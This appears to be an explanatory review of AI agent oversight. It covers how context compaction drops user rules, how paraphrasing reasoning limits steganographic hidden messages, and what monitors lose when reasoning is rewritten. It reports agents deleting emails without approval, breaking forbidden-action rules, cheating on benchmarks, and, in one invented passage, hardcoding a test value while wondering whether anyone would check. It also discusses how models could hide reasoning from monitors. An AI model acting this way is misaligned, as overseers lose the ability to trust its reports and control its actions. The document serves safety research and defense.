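Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it an inbox of 460 emails and a request much like Yue's, including the words "don't act until I tell you to." Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness, the software that runs the agent, compacted it using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. Scripted messages then told the agent to keep going, but none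 approved a deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterward it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the rule was missing from the summary. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

The 100 sessions came from only 20 runs, because the researchers continued each run from its summary five times, each time with a different message, such as "Go on." Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. With so few summaries, the 30 percent is a rough figure. Even so, the agent deleted emails much more often when the summary had lost the rule (28 of 75 sessions, or 37 percent) than when it had kept it (2 of 25, or 8 percent).

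### What happens at each compaction

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle from the code of OpenAI's Codex and reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other popular agents work the same way. The model's input begins with the system prompt (a fixed block of instructions from the developer) and a list of the available tools. Everything after that is history, which grows until compaction replaces it with a summary.

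New messages and results then accumulate after the summary until the next compaction, when the model summarizes them together with the old summary. Repeated compaction is therefore a chain of rewrites. Anything the first summary left out is also missing from the second, unless the user or the agent has since brought it up again.

The harness often still stores the full history, but rereading it is slow and expensive. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, using Claude Fable 5 to condense a history of 800,000 tokens into a fresh summary of 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to repeat this for every new request. Deployed agents build on the last summary instead.

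A model also has to write the summary before it knows what will come next. A rule about deleting emails is irrelevant while an agent is only listing them, but becomes relevant some steps later, when the summary is already final.

The stated purpose of the summary makes the omission more likely. Anthropic's default prompt, which Wang and colleagues reprint, asks for a summary that will let the model continue making progress, and mentions the state of the work, the next steps and anything learned. "Don't act until I tell you to" fits none of these categories, and an agent can continue the task without it and will probably finish sooner. The user also typed the rule only once, in a single sentence, whereas nearly every step of the history contains evidence of the task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 100,000 tokens of history shrank to a few hundred, so most single sentences had to be left out.

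### How many rules survive

To measure the loss more generally, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules that users might give, such as showing a draft before sending an email, never opening a certain folder, or using metric units. They added each rule to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use, and online research. Another model then checked whether the summary still stated the rule. A human also judged 50 of the cases and agreed with the model on all of them.

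On average, across very different methods, 17 percent of the rules survived one compaction. Two methods that cut text from the history without summarizing it kept almost none of the rules. Summaries by three open models kept about 9 percent on average, and summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50 percent. The table shows the percentage of rules kept by two of the models, each with Anthropic's general prompt and with OpenClaw's prompt, which has a section for "Constraints & Preferences."

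| Summarizing model | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | With a constraints section | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | With a constraints section | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini did better even though its histories were more than twice as long. With the constraints section, it kept nearly every rule in research histories but hardly any in chats, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will do in another. The chat results may be too pessimistic, because each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, which gave the summarizer some reason to treat a rule from the first one as out of date. However, each rule began with the words "For the rest of this session."

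The length of the history made a large difference. In tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, the better summarizers kept about 90 percent of the rules, and the share fell as the histories grew. Summaries of longer histories were about the same length, so each sentence in the history was less likely to be included. Compacting earlier might therefore protect rules, but it would also mean compacting more often, and these tests covered only one compaction at a time.

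Rules that appeared later in the history were also more likely to survive. With OpenClaw's prompt and tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of rules from the first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last. Users tend to state their rules at the start, where the loss is greatest. Calling a rule "an important constraint" helped somewhat, as did repeating it, although most of the gain from repetition came within the first ten repetitions.

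The researchers also collected 126 rules that people had written in real software requests on GitHub, together with the long histories of the agents that handled those requests. No method kept more than 29 percent of the rules.

Wang and colleagues tested whether losing a rule from the summary changes how an agent behaves. They chose six rules that an agent visibly follows or breaks, and let the agent respond freely. With only the summary, it complied 32 percent of the time, barely more than the 28 percent for an agent that had never received the rule. When the rule was repeated directly after the summary, compliance was 99.7 percent. With the full history and no compaction, it was 73 percent. A long history thus makes an agent less likely to follow a rule it can still read, and compaction removes most of the rule's remaining effect.

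### Testing whether the missing rule is the cause

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request that would break it. In one task, a company forbids its assistant to email outsiders. After a long stretch of ordinary work, a user asks it to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer. A program, rather than a model, checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule.

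With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction of that history, the models broke rules in 30 percent of runs. The rate was 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while GLM-5.1 broke none. When given no rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47 percent of runs, so compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

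Chen then had another model check which summaries still contained the rule. In 405 compacted runs, some of which included text designed to disturb the summary, agents broke the rule 38 percent of the time if the summary had dropped it and never if the summary had kept it. A rule that is easy to drop might also be one that models are inclined to break, so this alone doesn't prove that the omission caused the violations. But Chen also edited summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when it worked from a summary without the rule, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

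Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran a similar test with simulated office and engineering work on five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the seven Chen tested. Agents took unauthorized actions in none of the runs when the compacted history kept the limits on their authority, and in 87 percent when it omitted them. Because the researchers removed the limits deliberately, the study does not measure how often real summaries omit them.

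An agent that otherwise follows a rule can still break it when acting on another model's summary. Chen had three models write summaries and then had each model act on all of them. The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents broke the rule in five tasks. Each figure is based on 15 runs.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
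| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 percent when it worked from those of the other two. The summarizer mattered more than the agent, but Chen's conclusion that the failure depends only on the summarizer is a little too strong. With DeepSeek's summaries, the Claude agent broke the rule about a third as often as the DeepSeek agent did. Because the summarizer affects whether the agent follows the rule, a company that uses a cheaper model for compaction can't rely on safety tests of the agent alone.

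The same model can also behave differently in different software. GLM-5.1 kept the rule through compaction in Chen's main test, but broke it in 14 of 20 runs when Chen used the summarizing component of LangMem, a toolkit for building agents.

Shorter summaries lost rules more often. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which rose in a separate test from none before compaction to 78 percent after four rounds.

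Compaction raised violations of a company's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on email to outsiders, by 50 percentage points. These rules may exist only in the text that the harness gives the model. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models usually observe these norms without instruction because of their training. A safety test that covers only the general norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

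The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears in that text. When Chen put it in a system message that the harness preserved word for word, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from a user's instruction, 45 when it came from the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool. An agent can therefore lose instructions from its user while still retaining those from its developer.

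### Why benchmarks miss the loss

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in long programming and research tasks with stronger models. On ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch by running the original and reading its documentation. To prevent cheating, the first message forbids the agent from copying the original or using the internet, and requires it to write its own implementation. After a compaction, the agent sees these rules only if the summary includes them.

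On average, summaries lacked 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This difference probably explains part of the rise over time, because the two GPT models compacted far more often and produced most of the later summaries. Even so, once a summary has dropped a rule, nothing in the agent's context restates it.

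This did not show up in the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, performed about equally well whether the harness compacted their history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did clearly worse with early compaction, and only on one of the three benchmarks.

The tasks make compaction look harmless. The goal is fixed from the start, no user interrupts with new instructions, and the agent saves its work in files that it can read after a compaction to recover most of what it needs. But those files contain no trace of a rule against using the internet. The score is the number of tests the finished program passes, so an agent that forgets the rule loses no points and may gain some by cheating.

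In Salle and colleagues' runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, and the study did not find that forgetting the rules led them to cheat. The researchers suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to leave rules out of their summaries, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it. The evidence that lost rules change behavior comes from Chen's and Ying's experiments, which used shorter and simpler tasks.

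In real use, people add instructions as they go, so compaction can lose more of them. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions in which programmers worked with Claude Code and the history was compacted at least once. A model extracted 269 requirements that still applied when the history was compacted, and a judge checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries dropped 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of limits on what to change, but only 6 percent of requests for features.

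Overall, the summaries kept 81 percent of the requirements, far above the 17 percent that Wang and colleagues measured, but the two figures count different things. More than a third of the requirements in the real sessions were features, which summaries tend to keep. The rules in those sessions also concerned the work at hand, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted theirs into unrelated histories and mostly used much weaker summarizers. For a programmer using a leading tool, a better estimate is probably that one compaction loses about a third of the rules on conduct, which is still a high rate for an instruction such as "don't touch the production database."

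### Asking for the rule again

The simplest remedy is to tell the summarizer to keep every lasting instruction. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence saying this to Anthropic's prompt, many more rules survived in chat histories, but most were still lost. The share that survived rose from 1 to 25 percent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 percent with a Qwen model.

The user can also restate the rule after the compaction. In the inbox experiment, this cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. In some of the failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then acted on it. In others, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails in the same step. The summary may have partly caused these failures, since a reminder to wait can conflict with a summary that describes the task as deletion. Restating the rule also requires the user to notice that a compaction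 has happened and remember which rules were in force, and someone who has left an agent to work alone will do neither.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

A more reliable approach is to store the rules separately, so that no model rewrites them. In one version, which Chen calls constraint pinning, the harness keeps the exact wording of each rule and reinserts it after every compaction, adding about 47 tokens each time. This brought violations back to zero for all seven models. It did not make the agents overcautious either, as they completed 99 percent of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company.

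Pinning works only for rules that someone has identified and that make sense when quoted alone. It can't preserve an understanding that built up over a conversation. It also doesn't settle who may change a rule. In Chen's tests, a recent message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules led to violations in 17 percent of runs. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this to 10 percent. The model receives both the rule and the false update as text, so it can't reliably distinguish which has authority.

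Wang and colleagues automated the search for rules. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and lists any instructions meant to last. The harness attaches the list to every summary. The lists contained 90 to 95 percent of the inserted rules, and agents that received them complied 93 to 96 percent of the time. Extraction took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens. Extracting instructions is easier than summarizing because the model looks for one kind of thing in one message at a time and doesn't have to fit the result into a summary about something else.

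The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it misses rules that the agent finds in company documents. It is instructed to skip anything that applies only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases, which could exclude "don't touch that file while you fix this." In chat histories it missed 17 percent of the rules that limit actions, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. The inserted rules also stated that they applied to the whole session, and people are seldom so explicit. Finally, the published design adds rules to the list but has no step for removing them, so after Yue had approved a set of deletions, the list would still include the instruction to wait.

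Agents can break a rule even when it survives compaction word for word. In Chen's main test, where no false update arrived, agents never broke a pinned rule, while the agent in the inbox experiment broke a restated one in 13 percent of sessions. The experiments used different models, but they also differed in timing. Chen's forbidden request came soon after the compaction, whereas the inbox agent could work through up to another 100,000 tokens after reading the reminder. Agents followed a rule at the start of a long, uncompacted history only 73 percent of the time, so a harness may need to repeat pinned rules between compactions too.

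Some agents keep lasting instructions in a file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and that the agent added Yue's rule to it after the incident. A file helps only if the harness reloads it after each compaction or something prompts the agent to open it. Chen's rules from memory disappeared nearly as often as spoken instructions because they had entered the history as ordinary text. Memory systems may also rewrite what they store. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent security, 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on using it.

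### Saving or trimming the history

Keeping the full history on disk means nothing is lost for good. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes the design of a personal agent, warns that compaction errors are silent and that nobody can repair them once the original is gone. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that saved the full history before each compaction and gave the agent its location. No model's task scores improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not report whether the saved history preserved the rules. It seems unlikely to do so by itself, because an agent that no longer knows about a rule has no reason to search for it. The saved history is more useful to an overseer, who can compare it with the summary and see what is missing.

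A harness can also shorten the history without rewriting it, by replacing old tool results, such as the contents of files the agent has read, with short placeholders and leaving the user's messages unchanged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents solved as many programming problems this way as they did with summarizing, at lower cost, and infers that rewriting, more than shortening, causes agents to lose rules.

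Other results count against that inference. When Chen's harness discarded the oldest messages, agents broke the rules in 38 percent of runs, compared with 26 percent when a model summarized those messages. When the harness kept the oldest message and cut from the middle, agents broke no rules. Cutting text preserves a rule only if the harness keeps the message that contains it. Placeholders leave that message in place, but on a long enough job the remaining messages also fill the context window, and the harness has to summarize anyway.

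Software can also enforce some rules without relying on the model to remember them. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, agents that had lost their limits did no harm when their tools offered no forbidden action. An email program could refuse every deletion until the user clicks a button, but in the inbox experiment, deletions went through without separate approval. Such a check works for actions that a program can recognize, like deleting a file or spending more than $100. Checks are much harder to write for instructions such as "always cite the primary source" or "make the smallest change that fixes the problem," which the agent will follow only if they are still in its context.

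## Paraphrasing a model's reasoning to remove hidden messages

A trusted second model can paraphrase an agent's reasoning as a defense against steganography. The paraphrase is meant to remove any message hidden in the exact choice of words while keeping the visible meaning. This loss is deliberate, unlike the accidental loss of a rule when an agent summarizes its own history.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) showed in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that a model can learn to hide reasoning, then developed a test of this defense. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give answers that matched a user's political views, which it had to infer in steps from a short biography. Models that answered with no intermediate reasoning matched the user's views 54 percent of the time. Models that encoded one intermediate result in their wording, without visibly mentioning the user's politics,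 matched them 80 percent of the time. Random wording gave no such improvement, so the hidden result must have caused it.

Roger and Greenblatt devised the code themselves and taught it with 2,000 examples, but the model still failed to use it accurately in two of their six training runs. A real model would have to find a code on its own. Ordinary training might encourage this, because it rewards correct answers and sometimes penalizes reasoning that is long or that people dislike. However, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that hidden reasoning has proved much harder for models to learn than hidden messaging, and that nobody has yet observed it in a production model.

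### How much gets through a paraphrase

In Roger and Greenblatt's test, an encoder receives a user's question and a random string of bits, and hides the string in its answer. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string from the new version. A judge model scores the answer before and after the rewrite, because a paraphraser could remove any hidden message by deleting the text.

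The encoders and decoders were programs that could call language models without limit and use a shared method arranged beforehand. A model hiding its own reasoning would probably lack these advantages, so the test should overstate the danger. The paraphraser was GPT-3.5 Turbo, while most of the encoders used the stronger GPT-4. The paraphraser has to be too weak to read the hidden message, or it might treat the message as part of the meaning and preserve it.

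The measure of success is the capacity, which is the average number of hidden bits that reach the decoder. If the message has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly a fraction f of the time, the capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The two subtracted terms measure the remaining uncertainty about whether the decoded message is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages was the real one.

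Suppose the message has 6 bits, so there are 64 possible messages, and the decoder recovers it 25 percent of the time. The middle term is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5, and the last term is 0.75 × log₂(63/0.75), or about 4.8. The capacity is therefore 6 − 0.5 − 4.8, or about 0.7 bits. This is less than a quarter of the six bits (1.5) because the decoder can't tell which of its results are correct. If it recovered half of the messages, the capacity would be about 2 bits, and if it did no better than guessing (one in 64), the capacity would be zero.

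The formula counts a message with even one wrong bit as completely lost. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that this understates the true capacity, but they got similar results from two other estimates.

Roger and Greenblatt ran the test on 256 general requests and 254 mathematical questions. After paraphrasing, nearly every method of hiding information got fewer than 2 bits through per answer, and only the methods that most damaged the answers got more than 1 bit through. Given the length of the answers, they put the limit at 3 bits per kilobyte (about a thousand characters of English). This limit holds only if the paraphraser sees the user's question and keeps only what is relevant to answering it, and a separate check penalizes answers that look abnormal.

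Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities. That is too little for a long hidden calculation, and Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this limit would make encoded reasoning "mostly useless." But the total grows with the length of the text, so 100 kilobytes of reasoning could carry up to 300 bits. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that one hidden bit can matter a great deal if a decision depends on it, while a large hidden message may be useless. The limit is therefore more reassuring about hidden calculations than about hidden signals.

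The loss in quality depended on the task and was small on the mathematical questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's solutions kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the paraphraser was not simply solving the problems again. On the general requests, many of them open-ended, paraphrasing made the judge 8 percent less likely to prefer the answers over a set of reference answers. Roger and Greenblatt expect larger losses where exact wording matters, as in poetry. At the prices and speeds of October 2023, having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase GPT-4 would have added about 5 percent to the cost but 50 percent to the waiting time.

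These results come from models that are three years old, and a company today might want to paraphrase the reasoning of a model far stronger than any paraphraser it trusts. A weak paraphraser may not understand specialized text or code well enough to know what it can safely change. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) also finds that hidden messages encoded in a text's meaning survive paraphrasing better than those encoded in particular words.

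### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model is hiding reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic collected 10,000 scratchpads (written-out reasoning) in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved math problems correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. It then trained two copies of the base model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it learned to reason at length), one on the original scratchpads and the other on the paraphrases. If the exact wording had carried hidden reasoning, the copy trained on paraphrases should have solved fewer problems.

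The two copies' scores differed by only about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a rough limit on how much hidden reasoning could have helped. The paraphraser visibly standardized the text. If it disrupted at least a fifth of whatever the wording carried, hidden reasoning could account for at most five times the gap, or about 7 points. Reasoning as a whole was worth more than 50 points, judging by the much lower score of a copy trained to answer with an empty scratchpad. However, the one-fifth figure is a judgment from reading the paraphrases, and the calculation assumes that every part of the reasoning helps equally. If a small amount of visible reasoning provides most of the benefit, more of the rest could be hidden.

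In practice, the defense would paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it and make the model continue from the new version. Exploratory tests of this kind lowered Claude's accuracy, but the reason was unclear. Claude may have lost a hidden message, or it may just have been distracted by reasoning that didn't look like its own. Even asking it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered accuracy by 7 percent. Training a copy on paraphrases reduces the distraction because the copy learns to write in the new style.

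Anthropic ran the same test on a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported the results in the model's April 2026 system card. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased 9,000 scratchpads from mathematical problems, and the two copies again scored very similarly. Anthropic concludes that most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning is probably understandable to people. The result also eases the worry about weak paraphrasers, at least in mathematics, because Claude Sonnet 4 could rewrite a far more capable model's reasoning without removing what made it useful.

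The scratchpads came from a version of Mythos Preview that had completed most, but not all, of its training. Anthropic expects the final version would give similar results because it thinks any hidden reasoning would appear gradually. All the problems were mathematical and none involved tools, so the test provides little evidence about agents that send email or edit code. Anthropic also cautions that a model's reasoning may contain no hidden content and still omit information that would be useful to a monitor.

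Anwar and colleagues argue that either outcome of the test is hard to interpret. The table gives their reasons.

| Result | Apparent meaning | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The two copies score the same | The model did not rely on hidden content | The paraphraser preserved the hidden content, or neither copy learned to use it |
| The copy trained on paraphrases scores lower | The model relied on hidden content | The paraphraser deleted real steps, or its style was harder to learn |

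With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the copy trained on the original scratchpads did almost as well as the model that wrote them. That result weakens one of these objections, because the copy should have done much worse if hidden content had given the original model a large advantage that the copy couldn't learn to use.

The possibility that the paraphraser preserved hidden content is harder to rule out, partly because both of Anthropic's paraphrasers were Claude models. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in code. Other GPT-4.1 models appeared to interpret that reasoning better than GPT-5 models did, so models from the same family may share patterns that help them interpret one another's writing. Repeating Anthropic's test with another company's paraphraser would make a null result more convincing.

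Later Claude models raise other concerns for oversight. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, full of jargon and, on rare occasions, containing passages that are almost completely illegible. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Neither card's table of contents lists a repeat of the paraphrase test.

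### What a monitor could lose

The tests described so far measured the quality of answers and the number of problems solved. They did not measure whether a monitor could still find signs of trouble in the rewritten text. Suppose an agent that is repairing a program reasons as follows (the example is invented):

> Test 14 still fails. I could just write in the value it expects, though that's basically cheating. Would anyone look at this file? Let me fix the parser properly. No, that broke two other tests. I'll go back to writing in the value.

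A paraphraser that keeps only what is relevant to the task might return this:

> Test 14 fails. Repairing the parser breaks two other tests, so the solution is to enter the expected value directly.

The paraphrase correctly describes the action and gives a reason for it. An overseer who reads it might reject the shortcut as bad engineering. The original is more serious because it shows that the agent recognized the shortcut as cheating and wondered whether anyone would notice. That could be a reason to review all the agent's other work.

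Roger and Greenblatt's stricter paraphraser would probably remove this kind of evidence, because it was told to keep only what helps answer the user's question, and a thought about who might read a file does not. Monitors can depend on such thoughts. In one experiment, Anthropic instructed models to secretly complete a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most room to reason, they mentioned the side task in their reasoning on nearly every attempt, and the monitor flagged it. A paraphraser told to keep only what served the main task would have had to delete those passages.

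The loss isn't inevitable, because a paraphrase can change the wording of a doubt or a failed attempt and still keep it:

> The fourteenth test keeps failing. Entering its expected result by hand would work, but it would be cheating, and perhaps nobody reviews this file. I tried to fix the parser, but that made two more tests fail, so I'll enter the result by hand.

This version has new wording throughout, and a monitor could learn nearly as much from it as from the original.

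Odd wording is a harder problem because a paraphraser's job is to change the wording. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 uses unusual terms in nonstandard ways and can be difficult to interpret. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage from o3 and say it is unclear whether its strange words are harmless or an attempt to encode reasoning. A paraphraser has to guess what such a passage means. If it writes the guess in plain English, the monitor sees an ordinary sentence and has no reason to investigate. METR's marks for passages of uncertain meaning would solve this, but only if the paraphraser could identify its own guesses.

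The paraphrases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scratchpads kept the dead ends but sometimes changed the model's expressions of doubt, even where the mathematics stayed the same. In one problem, the model found the right answer, then wrote "Actually, hang on" and checked it. The paraphraser wrote "This is wrong" before checking the same correct calculation. In another problem, the model thought it had been overcomplicating things, and the paraphraser again wrote "This is wrong," so different kinds of hesitation became the same statement of error. Elsewhere, the paraphraser added "about" to an exact value.

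Scores on math problems don't reflect any of this, because a model can recheck a correct result and still get the right answer. It matters more when an agent is deciding whether to act. "Hang on, am I allowed to do this?" and "This is wrong" both interrupt a plan, but only the question shows an overseer that the agent was unsure whether it had permission.

A paraphraser that merges or skips steps can also hide errors in the reasoning. If it silently repairs or omits a bad step, the mathematics may look better than it was. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which studies whether monitors can detect errors in reasoning about hard technical problems, notes that a monitor able to check only conclusions will pass faulty arguments.

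### Tests of monitors on altered reasoning

No one appears to have published a comparison of the same monitor reading the same reasoning in raw, paraphrased and summarized form. The closest evidence comes from Anwar and colleagues, who altered the words in a model's reasoning and measured what another model could still learn from it.

The researchers used school mathematics problems and harder multiple-choice questions from many fields. They added statements expressing awareness of being tested to some of the model's reasoning. They then scrambled a growing share of the words, leaving the numbers readable, and gave the result to a second model to either predict the answer to the problem or detect awareness of being tested. Scrambling made almost no difference to predicting the answer, but it made the reasoning much less useful for detecting test awareness.

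Scrambling is cruder than paraphrasing, which leaves every sentence readable. But the experiment shows why the usual check on a paraphraser, that the model still gets its answers right, is too weak. The answers and the cues a monitor needs depend on different words, so a company that relies on this check alone can approve a paraphraser that removes those cues.

A paraphrase can also help a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips using private code words, which made their reasoning hard for other models to follow. They then trained a small model to paraphrase the reasoning, rewarding it when another model could use the text as well as the writer could and penalizing it when the paraphrase changed the writer's answer. Without the penalty, the paraphraser could have earned its reward by making the text useless to both models. The trained paraphraser kept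 the text useful to the writer and made it clearer to the other model, which could then use it almost as well as the writer. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the writer's answers did not achieve this.

This was a toy task with two possible answers, and the researchers knew what was hidden. Still, the result suggests that some paraphrasers should interpret the reasoning for the monitor as well as reword it. When reasoning is as dense as Claude Mythos 5's, a good paraphrase could increase its usable information, meaning how much the text helps a particular reader.

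A direct test would mix harmless transcripts with ones in which the agent's wrongdoing is already known. The same monitor would read all three forms of each transcript, and researchers would compare how many harmful cases it caught in each form at the same false-alarm rate. That rate must be held fixed because a paraphraser that writes "This is wrong" at every hesitation might lead the monitor to flag more transcripts of both kinds, which would catch more harmful cases but also waste more of the reviewers' time.

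### Telling the paraphraser what to keep

A prompt can specify features of the text that the paraphraser should preserve. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) studies whether models notice changes to their reasoning. In one of its prompts, a model is told to paraphrase the first half of another model's reasoning while keeping the formatting, including the blank spaces, as close to the original as possible. The prompt does not mention doubt, abandoned attempts or the strength of a claim.

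Anthropic's prompt for paraphrasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scratchpads had nearly the opposite aim. It specified common formatting and rules for standardizing the text, so that any content hidden in the style would be lost. Those rules may explain why different hesitations were rewritten as the same sentence.

A prompt written for oversight could tell the paraphraser to keep every abandoned attempt, in the original order, and to state each doubt at its original strength. It could also tell the paraphraser to keep any mention of rules, permission, tests or being watched, even if irrelevant to the task, and to mark its version of any unclear passage as a guess. These instructions would prevent the worst losses in the invented example, because the paraphraser would have to keep the thoughts about cheating and about who might look.

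Instructions like these are unlikely to work perfectly, since Belem and colleagues' instruction to leave certainty unchanged only partly worked. Finding the safest prompt would therefore require tests on actual reasoning that measure both how many hidden bits the paraphraser removes and how many warning signs it keeps. Nobody seems to have reported both measurements for the same paraphraser.

Removing hidden messages also conflicts with preserving what a monitor needs to read. Anything the paraphraser must reproduce could in principle carry a message, so protecting more features leaves more room for hidden content. Deleting everything except the bare solution gives the strongest protection against hidden messages but leaves the monitor with the least to read. A company has to decide which failure worries it more, and for current models the evidence points toward preserving what the monitor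 reads. Monitors have already caught models mentioning harmful side tasks in plain language, while the scratchpad tests found no sign that models depend on hidden reasoning in mathematics.

### Keeping the original for the monitor

A monitor loses no information when developers use paraphrasing only as an occasional test, because the deployed model still reasons in its own words. Paraphrasing conflicts with monitoring when developers make it a permanent part of how the model works. Schulz describes paraphrasing the reasoning either before the model gives its answer or at intervals during the reasoning, so that the model continues from the rewritten text.

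In either place, the harness can save the original before replacing it. After the model writes a passage of reasoning, the harness sends one copy to the monitor and another to the paraphraser. The model sees only the paraphrase and continues from it, so a hidden message can influence what the model does next only if the paraphrase preserves it. The monitor still has the original, including every odd word, doubt and failed attempt.

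Schulz also describes a proposal that divides the work between two models. The first reads the question and writes the reasoning. A paraphraser then produces several versions of that reasoning, and the second model reads the question and one of those versions and gives the answer. The paraphraser stays fixed while the two models learn. The second model never sees the original wording, but a monitor can still read it.

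A monitor that has the original can also spend more effort on a suspicious passage. In Anwar and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, a model that had more time to reason about the private code words worked out their meaning more often. It could not have done this if a paraphrase had replaced the code words.

The monitor needs the paraphrase as well as the original, because the model acted on the paraphrase. The agent in the invented incident report deleted 312 rows from a database. Suppose it had first written that the rows appeared to be duplicates but that it had checked only 40, and the paraphraser had returned "A check showed that the rows are duplicates." The agent would seem to have recklessly ignored its own doubt if the monitor saw only the original, and to have been careful if it saw only the paraphrase. The monitor needs both to see that the paraphraser introduced the mistake.

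The saved originals can't show what the model would have done without the paraphraser. Once the model has read that the rows are duplicates, it has no reason to check the other 272, so its later passages will contain no further doubts about them. The first original preserves the doubt, but the investigation it might have led to never happens. Running the monitor on each original before the model continues would help, since the monitor could detect that the paraphrase had dropped a condition and send the paraphrase back for correction. That would add a second delay to the one from paraphrasing.

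Developers can also choose to train the model with the paraphraser in place. Schulz argues that this could keep the model's language from drifting, because reasoning that the paraphraser can't understand would come back garbled and the model would do worse. But the model might also learn to hide things in ways that survive paraphrasing. Schulz suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only when the model is in use. If performance then holds up, that is some evidence that the model does not depend on hidden content. If it falls, the cause may again be distraction. Schulz calls such a loss a "monitorability tax," meaning performance or efficiency given up in return for reasoning that people can check.

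## AI summaries in real reporting lines to human decision-makers

In a working oversight system, people can often open the original behind a summary, but they need something to prompt them. So how much they miss depends on the checks on the summaries as well as how well a model writes them. The idea of giving supervisors layers of summaries goes back at least to 2021, when OpenAI tried it on novels.

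### Book summaries as a test of supervision

OpenAI wanted a way to supervise models on tasks that take people too long to evaluate. One such task is judging a summary of a book, which normally requires reading the book first. According to *Summarizing books with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2021), people can judge the summary faster if a model gives them summaries of the chapters.

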